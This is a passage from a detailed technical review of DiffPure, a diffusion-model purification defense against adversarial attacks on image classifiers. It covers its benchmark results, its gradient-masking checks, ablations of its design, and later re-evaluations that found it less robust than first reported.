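| $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, WideResNet-70-16 | 90.07 ± 0.97 / 71.29 ± 0.55 | 88.74 / 66.60 | 92.23 / 68.56 |
| $\ell_2$ 0.5, WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03 ± 0.35 / 78.58 ± 0.40 | 91.79 / 78.32 | 92.23 / 77.93 |
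| $\ell_2$ 0.5, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.68 ± 0.56 / 80.60 ± 0.57 | 92.41 / 80.86 | 95.74 / 81.44 |

The diffusion timestep was 0.1 for the $\ell_\infty$ rows and 0.075 for the $\ell_2$ rows. The competing defense in the third row, which uses extra data, has a slightly deeper network, WideResNet-34-10.

Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, DiffPure's robust accuracy was higher than that of the best rival without extra data, by 5.4 points on the smaller network and 4.7 on the larger one. Its standard accuracy, measured on clean images, was also over a point higher in both cases. The two leads are not independent evidence, because they come from the same images, purifier and kind of attack.

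The larger classifier raised DiffPure's robustness by only 0.65 points, or about three test images. Adversarial training gained more from a larger network and from extra training data. With both, it reached 68.56%, which cut DiffPure's lead to 2.7 points, or 14 images. Nie and colleagues describe DiffPure as largely outperforming the rivals with extra data. That description fits the results for the smaller network better, since DiffPure led by 7.9 points there.

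The strongest competing method in both $\ell_\infty$ rows was published by Sven Gowal and colleagues in 2021. They enlarged the training set with images from generative models, and diffusion models worked best. The comparison is therefore partly between using a diffusion model to generate extra training images, which adds nothing to the running time afterwards, and using one to clean every incoming image.

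DiffPure's advantage disappears under the $\ell_2$ limit. On the smaller network, its robust accuracy was 0.26 points higher than the rival's, a difference of about one image, and the rival had better standard accuracy. On the larger network, a rival without extra data was ahead by the same margin, and another with extra data was ahead by 0.84 points in robust accuracy and 3 points in standard accuracy. None of the differences in robust accuracy is large enough to rank the methods. A defender who knew that attacks would stay within this limit would have had little reason to accept DiffPure's much longer running time.

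Still, DiffPure achieved this tie using an ordinary classifier that had not been trained on adversarial examples. Without purification, AutoAttack reduced the WideResNet-28-10's accuracy to 0% under both limits.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues limited adversarial perturbations to an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 4/255 and used a diffusion timestep of 0.15. They tested two convolutional networks and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to each other.

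| Classifier | DiffPure, standard | DiffPure, robust | Best rival, standard | Best rival, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.79 ± 0.43 | 40.93 ± 1.96 | 64.02 | 37.89 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16 ± 0.75 | 44.39 ± 0.95 | 68.46 | 39.25 |
| DeiT-S | 73.63 ± 0.62 | 43.18 ± 1.27 | 66.50 | 35.50 |

The standard error from drawing 512 images is 2.2 points here, slightly more than on CIFAR-10, because the scores are closer to 50%. On ResNet-50, DiffPure led by 3.0 points, or 16 images. The scores also had a spread of nearly 2 points between runs, so this lead could easily be due to chance. Its 5.1-point lead on WideResNet-50-2 is more convincing.

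The largest of the three gains, 7.7 points on DeiT-S, is the ImageNet figure in the paper's introduction, but it is also the least reliable. Nie and colleagues took the competing DeiT-S defense's score from its own paper instead of retesting it on their 512 images. The other competing ImageNet defenses scored 0.7 to 2.9 points higher on those images than on RobustBench's. If the same were true of the DeiT-S defense, the gain on the same images would be about 5 to 7 points.

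Part of that gap also reflects the state of adversarial training for transformers at the time. Nie and colleagues note that recipes for convolutional networks could not simply carry over, because they constrained a transformer's training too strongly. DiffPure avoided the problem because it does not retrain the classifier. A defender could therefore switch to a better classifier without working out how to train it adversarially, which is a practical advantage even if the number of points it adds is uncertain.

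In 2026 Nguyen and colleagues reported 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at the same limit and called it a new record. DiffPure had already reached 44.39% on WideResNet-50-2 in 2022, so they evidently do not consider the older figure comparable.

### Attacks that rivals had not trained for

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. To test whether DiffPure is more robust to a change of attack, Nie and colleagues used it to defend a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 against three attacks: AutoAttack at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, AutoAttack at $\ell_2$ 1, and StAdv with a limit of 0.05. They kept the diffusion timestep at 0.125 for all three.

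Three of the competing defenses had each been trained on one of these attacks. Others, including perceptual adversarial training (PAT) and the later Adv. CRAIG, were designed to handle unforeseen attacks. PAT limits perturbations by how much they change the way an image looks.

| Defense | Standard accuracy | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on $\ell_\infty$ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
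| Adversarial training on $\ell_2$ | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| PAT | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| Adv. CRAIG | 83.2 | 40.0 | 33.9 | 49.6 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 ± 0.8 | 70.0 ± 1.2 | 70.9 ± 0.6 | 55.0 ± 0.7 |

An attacker can choose the method, so each defense is at most as robust as its lowest score. The lowest scores were 55.0% for DiffPure, 33.9% for Adv. CRAIG, 30.2% for PAT, 7.8% for the network trained on $\ell_2$ attacks and below 5% for the other two specialists. An attacker who tried all three methods on every image could lower these scores further.

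This was DiffPure's strongest result in 2022. It beat the methods for unforeseen attacks by 30 and 36 points, far more than sampling error could explain. A somewhat weak attack wouldn't account for leads that large, but a very weak one could.

The comparison favours DiffPure in two ways. The other methods' scores come from earlier papers, so they cover different images. Those methods are also weaker than the best of their kind. The ResNet-50 trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks had 49.0% robust accuracy against those attacks, 16 points below the best WideResNet-28-10. DiffPure scored about 70% with both architectures, so using a ResNet-50 widened its lead.

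The margin was much smaller for StAdv, with DiffPure at 55.0% and the network trained on that attack at 53.9%. StAdv shifts pixels instead of adding a faint pattern to them, and a slightly bent picture can still look natural, so a denoiser is less likely to straighten it. StAdv needed the largest diffusion timestep of the three attacks, and Nie and colleagues suggest from this that it changes the images most.

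Although this test used a single timestep, Nie and colleagues knew which three attacks they would use when they chose it.

### Comparison with other purifiers

Nie and colleagues switched from AutoAttack to BPDA with EOT, the usual attack on earlier purifiers, to test all the purifiers in the same way.

On CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, DiffPure reached 81.40 ± 0.16% robust accuracy at its usual timestep of 0.1, compared with 70.01% for Yoon and colleagues' purifier, 54.90% for Hill and colleagues', and 15% for a method that masks parts of an image and reconstructs them. Lowering the timestep to 0.075 reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 77.43 ± 0.19% but raised its standard accuracy by two points to 91.03%. This test apparently didn't use the usual sample of 512 images, because the code instructions call for five groups of images instead of eight, and 512 isn't divisible by five.

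The attack is the same for every purifier, but it isn't equally strong against all of them. Croce and colleagues had retested Yoon and colleagues' purifier a few months before DiffPure appeared. Ten steps of PGD, with directly computed gradients and 200 EOT samples per step, cut its robust accuracy to 33.7% on 1,000 images, less than half the BPDA figure. Nie and colleagues cite Croce and colleagues' paper for its advice on testing but use the older BPDA score in their comparison.

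DiffPure's own results show the same weakness on a smaller scale. It scores 81.40% under BPDA, nearly 11 points higher than under AutoAttack with the same classifier, limit and timestep. Lee and Kim later repeated the BPDA test and got 81.45%, so the measurement is sound, but it is little evidence of what a better-informed attacker could do. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists BPDA with EOT as ineffective against diffusion-based purifiers.

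Nie and colleagues also compared DiffPure with older generative models on CelebA-HQ, again using BPDA and EOT for the attack, with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 16/255. One was NVAE, an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs images. The others used StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates realistic faces. They found the code that reproduces each portrait by optimization, with a trained encoder, or with both.

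| Purifier | Glasses, standard | Glasses, robust | Smiling, standard | Smiling, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 99.43 | 0.00 | 93.55 | 0.00 |
| StyleGAN2, optimization | 97.76 | 10.80 | 93.49 | 3.41 |
| StyleGAN2, encoder and optimization | 99.37 | 26.37 | 93.68 | 0.78 |
| StyleGAN2, encoder | 93.95 | 75.00 | 90.55 | 40.40 |
| DiffPure, $t^*=0.4$ | 93.87 | 89.47 ± 1.18 | 89.78 | 55.73 ± 0.97 |
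| DiffPure, $t^*=0.5$ | 93.77 | 90.63 ± 1.10 | 87.62 | 59.12 ± 0.37 |

The purifiers with the best standard accuracy were the least robust, probably because a model that can reproduce a clean portrait almost perfectly can also reproduce the adversarial perturbation. The encoder alone is less exact, so it loses more of the perturbation. Adding optimization, which fits the attacked image more closely, removed most of the encoder's gain in robustness.

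DiffPure's lead over the encoder was 15.6 points for glasses and 18.7 for smiling. These are two-way decisions, so the scores can't be judged by the same standard as those on CIFAR-10. A system that gave the same answer for every portrait would be immune to attack. If about half the people are smiling, it would also be right about half the time, which makes DiffPure's 59% look modest. For glasses, always answering "no" would be right much more often, because most people in such portraits don't wear them.

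BPDA is also especially weak at these settings, because the added noise is so strong that denoising generates much of the detail anew, and the purified image is no longer close to the input. The two CelebA-HQ scores are best read as a ranking of purifiers under one weak attack.

### Checks for gradient masking

Croce and colleagues had retested nine defenses that do extra computation on each incoming image and found every one less robust than its own paper reported. Among other tests, they recommended transferring perturbations made for the classifier alone, using a black-box attack, and running a strong white-box attack on the whole defense.

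Nie and colleagues added the first two tests in an appendix, along with an attack on the diffusion model alone. The table combines these results with the earlier ones for CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, using a WideResNet-28-10 and $t^*=0.1$.

| Attack | Source of the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the classifier, transferred to DiffPure | Classifier | 89.58 ± 0.49 |
| Square attack | None | 85.42 ± 0.65 |
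| PGD on the diffusion model | Purifier | 85.04 ± 0.86 |
| BPDA with EOT | Classifier, with the purifier as identity | 81.40 ± 0.16 |
| PGD on the whole system | Purifier and classifier | 75.91 ± 0.74 |
| AutoAttack on the whole system | Purifier and classifier | 70.64 ± 0.39 |

The transferred perturbations had no apparent effect on accuracy, given that DiffPure's standard accuracy is 89.02%. The results were similar for $\ell_2$ attacks (90.37%) and on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 (67.01%). These results do show that DiffPure removes perturbations that weren't designed to survive it.

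However, this is an easy test. Croce and colleagues warn that AutoAttack is not ideal for transfer, because once it finds an image that the classifier mislabels, it doesn't try to increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. The image may be just across the decision boundary, where a small change can restore the correct label. In one of their case studies, a defense had 60.9% robust accuracy against transferred AutoAttack images but 52.2% against images made by continuing to maximize the loss. Transfer also depends on the model used to make the perturbations. In 2026, Wang and colleagues made perturbations against one short diffusion purifier instead of a bare classifier. On ImageNet-style pictures with a perturbation limit of 4/255, these transferred to other purifiers, including filters and image compression, with an average success rate of 80.4%.

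The Square attack is AutoAttack's black-box component. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues describe it in *Square Attack* as a random search that changes square patches at random positions. It uses only the classifier's output scores, so misleading gradients can't affect it. Without DiffPure, it reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's robust accuracy to 0.33%. With DiffPure, robust accuracy was 85.42% on CIFAR-10, 88.02% under the $\ell_2$ limit and 62.88% on ImageNet, each well above the corresponding AutoAttack score.

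Nie and colleagues conclude that these results "directly show DiffPure's insensitivity to gradient masking." They reason that if the gradients were useless, the attack without gradients should have done better than the attacks that use them. The results rule out the most extreme kind of masking. But Croce and colleagues recommend black-box attacks for the more limited purpose of verifying that a defense is more robust than the bare classifier.

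The Square attack also has trouble with random defenses for a reason unrelated to gradients. Its random search depends on measuring whether each trial change helped the attack, and the fresh noise the purifier adds on every run can make that measurement wrong. An 85% score may therefore reflect errors in the search as much as a robust system, and a white-box attack should beat that result easily.

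In the third check, the attacker ignored the classifier and tried to maximize the mean squared error between the diffusion model's input and output. DiffPure's accuracy was 85.04% under this attack, compared with 75.91% when the same kind of PGD attack targeted the whole system. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, the figures were 90.82% and 84.83%. This doesn't show that the diffusion model is hard to exploit, because a purified image can differ a lot from the original without changing class, and the attack didn't favor differences that change the label. A useful attack on the diffusion model needs to use the classifier to find those differences.

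None of these checks measures the accuracy of the gradients, because a gradient can contain large errors and still beat all the alternatives in the table. Since PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ limit uses only the gradient's signs, a small step of size $\alpha$ raises the loss by about

$$\alpha\sum_i s_i\,|g_i|$$

where $g_i$ is the true gradient for colour value $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the attacker has its sign right and −1 if not. Suppose the components are all equally large and the attacker gets 60% of the signs right. The step then achieves $0.6-0.4=0.2$, or 20%, of the possible increase. That is far better than a random direction, which achieves nothing on average, so such an attack could easily beat a black-box search while missing most of the damage that correct gradients would do.

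The order of the scores in the table is consistent with this explanation. AutoAttack with adjoint gradients was the strongest attack that Nie and colleagues tried, which shows that the gradients carried real information. Measuring how much information they lacked requires comparing them with a more accurate gradient, which Nie and colleagues did only for their one-dimensional Gaussian example.

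## Which design choices produce the robustness

Nie and colleagues changed DiffPure's parts one at a time. Removing the fresh noise from the denoising steps had the largest effect, lowering robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.64% to 39.86%. Later tests with better gradients found that removing this noise made a difference of 11 percentage points or less. If the attacker knows the random numbers in advance, most of the robustness disappears.

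### How much noise to add

As Nie and colleagues increased $t^*$ on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell under AutoAttack with either limit and under StAdv. The decline at large $t^*$ comes from the purification errors described earlier, which affect even unattacked images.

The text of the DiffPure paper gives the best $t^*$ as 0.075 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 0.1 for $\ell_2$ and 0.15 for StAdv, but the main results use 0.1 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.075 for $\ell_2$. The text probably has the two values swapped. It also argues that stronger perturbations need a larger $t^*$ and that the $\ell_2$ attack changes images the least, which only makes sense if $\ell_2$ has the smallest value. The BPDA results for $\ell_\infty$ also favour 0.1 over 0.075.

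Lee and Kim repeated the test in 2023 with more accurate gradients. They shortened the purifier to five denoising steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation, and varied $t^*$ from 0.03 to 0.3. They attacked 512 images using PGD with 200 steps and 20 EOT samples. The curves had the same shape, but robust accuracy peaked at about $t^*=0.2$, twice DiffPure's setting. It was 44.8% at 0.1 and 50.4% at 0.2. Kang and colleagues likewise found that short diffusion times were vulnerable to their attack and that a moderate one was most robust.

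The best diffusion time $t^*$ depends on the attack used to find it, and a defender who tunes it against a weak attack may add too little noise. The value 0.2 comes from tests of a five-step purifier, so it may not be best for the original DiffPure. Lee and Kim also point out that proper validation is generally impossible, because the diffusion model trains without adversarial examples.

### Random or deterministic denoising

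Nie and colleagues compared three ways of denoising with the same diffusion model, using AutoAttack at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 and a WideResNet-28-10:

| Denoising method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random (DiffPure) | 89.02 ± 0.21 | 70.64 ± 0.39 |
| Deterministic | 90.79 ± 0.12 | 39.86 ± 0.98 |
| Langevin sampling | 87.36 ± 0.09 | 38.54 ± 1.55 |

The first two used $t^*=0.1$. The Langevin sampler has no such setting, so Nie and colleagues tried 96 combinations of three other settings and kept the best. The deterministic version still adds random noise to the image at the start, but then follows an equation with no fresh noise:

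$$dx=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[x+s_\theta(x,t)\big]dt$$

The DiffPure paper suggests that Langevin sampling does badly because it uses the score network only at its lowest noise level, the level meant for clean images. The paper attributes the deterministic version's poor result to its lack of randomness, citing randomized smoothing. But the smoothing guarantee depends only on the noise added to the input, which is the same in the deterministic and stochastic versions, so it can't explain the 31-point gap between them.

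The table is consistent with two explanations for that gap. Fresh noise may protect the classifier, because the attacker has to choose a perturbation without knowing what the purifier will do to it. Or the noise may have made the attacker's gradients unreliable, in which case the random version only looked more robust.

Nie and colleagues also tried choosing $t^*$ at random for each purification. The fixed setting gave 70.64 ± 0.39% robust accuracy. Drawing $t^*$ from 0.085 to 0.115 gave 72.14 ± 1.45%, and drawing it from 0.075 to 0.125 gave 69.21 ± 2.74%. These spreads are too large for either difference to mean much. Standard accuracy fell slightly, to 88.86% with the narrower range and 88.04% with the wider one.

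Better gradients test the two explanations more directly. The next table compares random and deterministic denoising on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255. It includes results from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which used checkpointing to compute exact gradients and tested 1,024 images with 20 PGD steps and 10 EOT samples.

| Test | Random | Deterministic | Difference |
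|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, adjoint gradients | 70.64 | 39.86 | 30.8 |
| Lee and Kim, DiffPure and a ten-step deterministic version | 46.84 | 35.96 | 10.9 |
| Lee and Kim, five steps, $t^*=0.1$ | 44.77 | 37.15 | 7.6 |
| Lee and Kim, five steps, $t^*=0.2$ | 50.43 | 51.29 | −0.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, smaller diffusion model | 47.27 | 42.19 | 5.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, newer diffusion model (EDM) | 62.50 | 60.45 | 2.1 |

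Between the first two rows, the random purifier lost 24 points and the deterministic one lost 4. Most of the original gap therefore came from an attack that worked much better on the deterministic version. But the adjoint method doesn't always work well without fresh noise, as Lee and Kim found when they tested the ten-step deterministic purifier.

Random denoising is still more robust at DiffPure's usual noise level, but by a smaller margin. Liu and colleagues write that the deterministic version was more robust, but their table shows the opposite. Under an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, the two were about equally robust with the smaller model, at 69.3% for random denoising and 70.0% for deterministic.

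Liu and colleagues also tried adding more randomness to DiffPure by using the optional corrector in Song and colleagues' sampler. The corrector takes an extra noisy step after each denoising step. It raised robust accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks bounded by 8/255 from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered standard accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%. Against $\ell_2$ attacks, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points.

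### When the attacker knows the random draws

To measure how much DiffPure-style purifiers depend on being unpredictable, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the actual random numbers that the purifier would use. They tested the smaller diffusion model with random denoising:

| Random draws the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noising step only | 45.41% |
| Denoising steps only | 35.25% |
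| Both | 16.80% |

Knowing only the noise from the first step hardly helped the attacker, because the denoising was still unpredictable. When the attacker already knew the denoising draws, also knowing the first step's noise reduced robustness by 18 points. Each source of randomness partly makes up for the loss of the other. In the deterministic version, only the first step's noise is random, and the defense lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew it.

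Yuezhang and Wei ran the same kind of test. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 59.3% against PGD with EOT to 23.7% when the attacker knew all the draws. On ImageNet at 4/255, it fell from 59.0% to 29.5%. The ImageNet attacks used BPDA, which ignores the purifier's gradient, so 29.5% is probably too high. Their CIFAR-10 attack also seems weaker than Liu and colleagues', since robust accuracy was 12 points higher on a similar purifier.

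Liu and colleagues note that an attacker could know the draws by learning the seed of the random number generator. Otherwise the attacker has to choose the perturbation first. Let $\xi$ stand for all the random draws, and let $W(\delta,\xi)$ equal 1 if perturbation $\delta$ leads to a wrong label and 0 if not. Then

$$\max_\delta\ \mathbb E_\xi\big[W(\delta,\xi)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E_\xi\Big[\max_\delta W(\delta,\xi)\Big]$$

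The left side is the highest possible success rate for an attacker who must choose the perturbation before the noise is drawn, and the right side is the highest for one who sees the draws first. DiffPure's robust accuracy with fresh noise is therefore at least as high as it would be against a perfect attacker who knew the draws. But 20 steps of PGD may miss perturbations that work, so 16.80% is not a guaranteed minimum.

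The difference between 16.80% and 47.27% reflects both the real disadvantage of choosing a perturbation before the random draws are known and any weakness in the attack that had to do so. Yuezhang and Wei attribute the difference to gradient masking that EOT cannot remove. Perturbations they computed for two different sets of draws had a correlation of only 0.08, and an EOT perturbation had a correlation of 0.17 with one computed for the draws used in the test.

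They explain the effect of this mismatch with a simple geometric model. Near a given image, a perturbation succeeds if it goes far enough in one particular direction, and its other components hardly matter. They checked this on the unprotected classifier by gradually turning random perturbations toward the adversarial direction for 1,000 images. For most images, accuracy dropped abruptly at a certain angle, consistent with the model. With a purifier, each set of random draws has its own adversarial direction, so a perturbation made for one set usually doesn't go far enough in the direction that matters for another. When they tested perturbations on a different set of draws, 77.4% of CIFAR-10 images were still classified correctly.

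Gradient masking is a questionable name for this. The EOT gradient can be correct even if it has a low correlation with the ideal perturbation for one set of draws, because no attacker can aim at draws that haven't happened yet. Kassis and colleagues prove that EOT with exact gradients optimizes the right objective for an attacker facing fresh noise, which is the average chance of a wrong label.

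Liu and colleagues tested whether one perturbation could work against many sets of random draws. They limited the purifier to 128 sets, all known to the attacker, and averaged the attack direction over them. The classifier's loss rose much less than when they attacked a single known set, which supports the view that randomness gives some real protection. The evidence is limited because they used only 128 images and a single gradient step. A longer search might find a perturbation that works better across the sets.

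Some perturbations work across many random draws, at least on larger images. Wang and colleagues reported an average transfer success of 80.4%. If that figure covers the eight purifiers they list as targets, the five diffusion-based ones must average at least 68.6%, even if every attack on the other three succeeded. The randomness in those five purifiers evidently failed to stop most perturbations made for a different system.

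*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) removes the randomness altogether. Its purifier searches near the input for an image that the score network can reconstruct well after noise is added. The noise samples are fixed, and Hoang and colleagues assume the attacker knows them, so EOT is unnecessary and no hidden random draws can inflate the measured robustness. They report that the purifier is considerably more robust than earlier ones against attackers with full knowledge of the defense, though they concede that such attackers may be less realistic.

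### How denoising weakens a perturbation

Even when the attacker knew every random draw, the classifier with DiffPure still labeled about 17% to 24% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with none for an unprotected classifier. Some of the robustness must therefore come from something other than randomness.

DiffPure increases the $\ell_2$ distance between the attacked image and the original, as described earlier, so its robustness doesn't come from bringing them closer together. In Yuezhang and Wei's tests, the largest change to any colour value also rose, from 8 levels to about 81. The same happened on ImageNet, and with random noise in place of an attack. Most of this distance has little to do with the perturbation. Yuezhang and Wei found that the purifier's own noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as small differences in the input did.

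A better guide is the compression described earlier. Yuezhang and Wei measure it as the ratio of the distances between two versions of an image after and before purification, with the same random draws for both, and call this the compression rate:

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\|f_\xi(x+\eta)-f_\xi(x)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

$f_\xi$ is the purifier with random draws $\xi$, and $\eta$ is a small random change to the image. A rate of 0.2 means that a fifth of the change remains after purification. The rate was measured for three purifiers on CIFAR-10, and each was attacked with all the draws known. The "no noising" version skips the first step, which adds noise, and only denoises.

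| $t^*$ | Random: rate | Random: robust | No noising: rate | No noising: robust | Deterministic: rate | Deterministic: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 0.461 | 0.6% | 0.641 | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.420 | 1.0% | 0.355 | 3.5% | 0.499 | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.299 | 8.6% | 0.248 | 18.5% | 0.364 | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 0.195 | 34.9% | 0.281 | 10.9% |
| 0.15 | 0.201 | 35.3% | 0.177 | 43.0% | 0.241 | 15.6% |

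These results help explain why robust accuracy first rises with $t^*$. More denoising removes more of a perturbation. Kang and colleagues suggest that short purifiers are vulnerable because their gradients are easier to compute. That may be part of the reason, but robust accuracy still rose in these tests, where the attacker had no randomness to deal with.

The table also shows that random denoising has an advantage besides unpredictability. At $t^*=0.1$, it kept 23.7% of images correctly classified even when the attacker knew every random draw, more than twice as many as deterministic denoising. The two equations suggest that this is because random denoising doubles the score to remove the fresh noise it adds, and the stronger pull also shrinks differences between images.

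In the earlier one-dimensional Gaussian example, with a data variance of 0.01 and $t^*=0.1$, random denoising leaves 8% of the difference between two noisy inputs, while the deterministic equation leaves $\sigma_0/\sigma_{t^*}$, or 30%. So Nie and colleagues were right that random denoising is more robust at their setting, but part of the reason is that it uses the score more strongly.

The noising step contributes little to the compression. At $t^*=0.1$ it shrinks differences by only about 5%, and the purifier without it was more robust at every $t^*$ in the table. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* had also dropped the noising step, with a consistent result. These findings are hard to reconcile with the original explanation of DiffPure, in which the noising step washes out the perturbation.

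Yuezhang and Wei then tried to predict robust accuracy from compression alone. At a rate of 0.231, a random change of 8 levels per colour value shrinks to the equivalent of about 1.8 levels. They measured how large a perturbation the bare classifier could withstand on purified clean images, and used this to estimate how many images would survive. For $t^*=0.1$, the predictions were close to the measured values, at 26.0% for random denoising (measured 23.7%), 40.9% without noising (measured 34.9%) and 10.6% for deterministic denoising (measured 10.9%). The first two predictions are too high, which is unsurprising because the rate is an average over random changes.

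The method looks less accurate on ImageNet. It predicts 42.2% accuracy for random denoising, but Yuezhang and Wei's own BPDA attack with known draws left only 29.5%. The setups may not be the same, because the standard accuracies in the two experiments differ by five points.

### More steps and repeated passes

Lee and Kim found that purifiers with more denoising steps were more robust, and that random denoising gained more from them than deterministic denoising did. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that much of this gain comes from better images in general. At $t^*=0.1$, their random purifier had the following accuracy:

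| Denoising steps | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.5% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 36.7% |
| 20 | 81.5% | 45.2% |
| 50 | 85.5% | 46.8% |
| 100 | 85.9% | 47.3% |

With five steps, the purifier ruined about half the images even without an attack. From 20 steps onward, about 55% of the images it handled correctly without an attack also survived one, so further steps added little. The deterministic version stayed between 41.7% and 43.2% from 5 steps to 100. Lee and Kim's five-step random purifier reached 44.8% robust accuracy, so using few steps doesn't have to be so damaging. Their sampler matches the fresh noise to the length of each jump, which may explain the difference.

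Lee and Kim also purified each image several times in a row, as Wang, Lyu and colleagues had done in GDMP. On CIFAR-10, each extra pass lowered standard accuracy and raised robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, with $t^*=0.2$, a second pass lowered standard accuracy from 64.8% to 59.1% and raised robust accuracy from 19.8% to 25.0%. The robust accuracies are the lowest from attacks that copied one or two of the passes.

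Some of the gain from extra purification passes may arise because they make the defense harder to attack. On CIFAR-10, the best attack against one or two passes used the same number of passes as the defense. Against three passes, an attack using only two worked better, and against five, an attack using only three did. An attack should not get weaker by following the defense more closely, so the attacks on the longer purifiers probably did not find the best perturbations.

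The same caution applies to the purifier that Lee and Kim built from these results. It makes eight passes, with little noise in the first six and more in the last two, and combines ten runs into one prediction. On CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, it reached 55.8% robust accuracy, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure. Each run takes 470 network calls, but the strongest of the six approximations they used to attack it took only seven. Accuracy under the other five ranged from 56.1% to 62.7%, so the result depends on which approximation the attacker chooses. A more exact gradient could well lower the accuracy further.

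### Combining purification with adversarial training

DiffPure works as easily with an adversarially trained classifier as with an ordinary one. Nie and colleagues combined it with an adversarially trained classifier that had also used extra training data, and reported better robust accuracy under both limits. The gain over DiffPure with an ordinary classifier was larger under the $\ell_2$ limit, where adversarial training alone was about as good as DiffPure.

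Lee and Kim found the opposite at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255. They used the five-step purifier with two adversarially trained classifiers. One was trained with TRADES, a method that balances standard accuracy against robustness, and the other was one of the 2021 networks from Gowal and colleagues. The first row shows their results for an ordinary classifier with the same purifier.

| Classifier | No purification | $t^*=0.1$ | $t^*=0.2$ |
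|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 0 | 44.77 ± 1.48 | 50.43 ± 1.11 |
| TRADES | 55.32 | 54.02 ± 0.98 | 51.52 ± 1.96 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 69.03 | 58.24 ± 0.49 | 52.97 ± 1.38 |

Purification lowered the stronger network's robust accuracy by 11 points at $t^*=0.1$ and by 16 at $t^*=0.2$. The comparison slightly favors the bare network, because the attack on it used 20 steps and the attack on the network with purification used 200. But even AutoAttack left the bare network at 66.1%, 8 points above the network with purification. The 1.3-point drop for TRADES at $t^*=0.1$ is too small to be meaningful.

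At $t^*=0.2$ all three classifiers scored within 2.5 points of each other, so purification had removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. This is probably because the adversarially trained classifiers learned to tolerate changes of up to 8 levels per colour value, while purification can change some values by ten times as much. Nie and colleagues probably got a different result because of how they computed gradients. Ordinary backpropagation is enough to attack the classifier alone, but their attack on the purifier and classifier together had to use the adjoint method, which made the combination look more robust than it was.

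Training the purifier on attacks has worked better than training the classifier on them. Liu and colleagues computed perturbations that misled a classifier after denoising, reshaped them to resemble Gaussian noise, and trained the diffusion model to remove them along with ordinary noise. This raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 55.96% to 62.11% with no loss of standard accuracy, and from 48.93% to 55.76% against a stronger attack with 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples. With the smaller diffusion model, the retrained purifier was also more robust when the attacker knew every random draw, so the training improved the purification itself. It also raised robust accuracy from 48.9% to 52.5% for a larger classifier that was not used in the training.

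## Re-evaluations by other groups

Since 2022, other groups have re-evaluated DiffPure with better gradients and different attacks, still scoring each attacked image on one random purification, as the DiffPure paper did. On CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, their strongest attacks reduce robust accuracy to between 42% and 51%, compared with 70.64% in the DiffPure paper. Adversarially trained networks of the same size have robust accuracy above 60%. On ImageNet, the new estimates range from 28% to 39%, but most of them have a weakness in the sample or the attack.

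The table lists the $\ell_\infty$ results, with perturbations limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. It includes the DiffPure scores from *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which lists them as a baseline for its own purifier.

| Source | Dataset and classifier | Attack | Gradient | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, 200 steps | Adjoint | 512 | 74.38% |
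| Lee and Kim | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack, 100 steps | Surrogate | 512 | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, 200 steps | Surrogate | 512 | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | PGD, 200 steps | Surrogate | 512 | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | DiffAttack, 100 steps | Adjoint | 512 stated | 46.88% |
| Kang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffAttack, 100 steps | Adjoint | 512 stated | 45.31% |
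| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, 20 steps | Exact | 1,024 | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, 200 steps | Exact | 1,024 | 48.93% |
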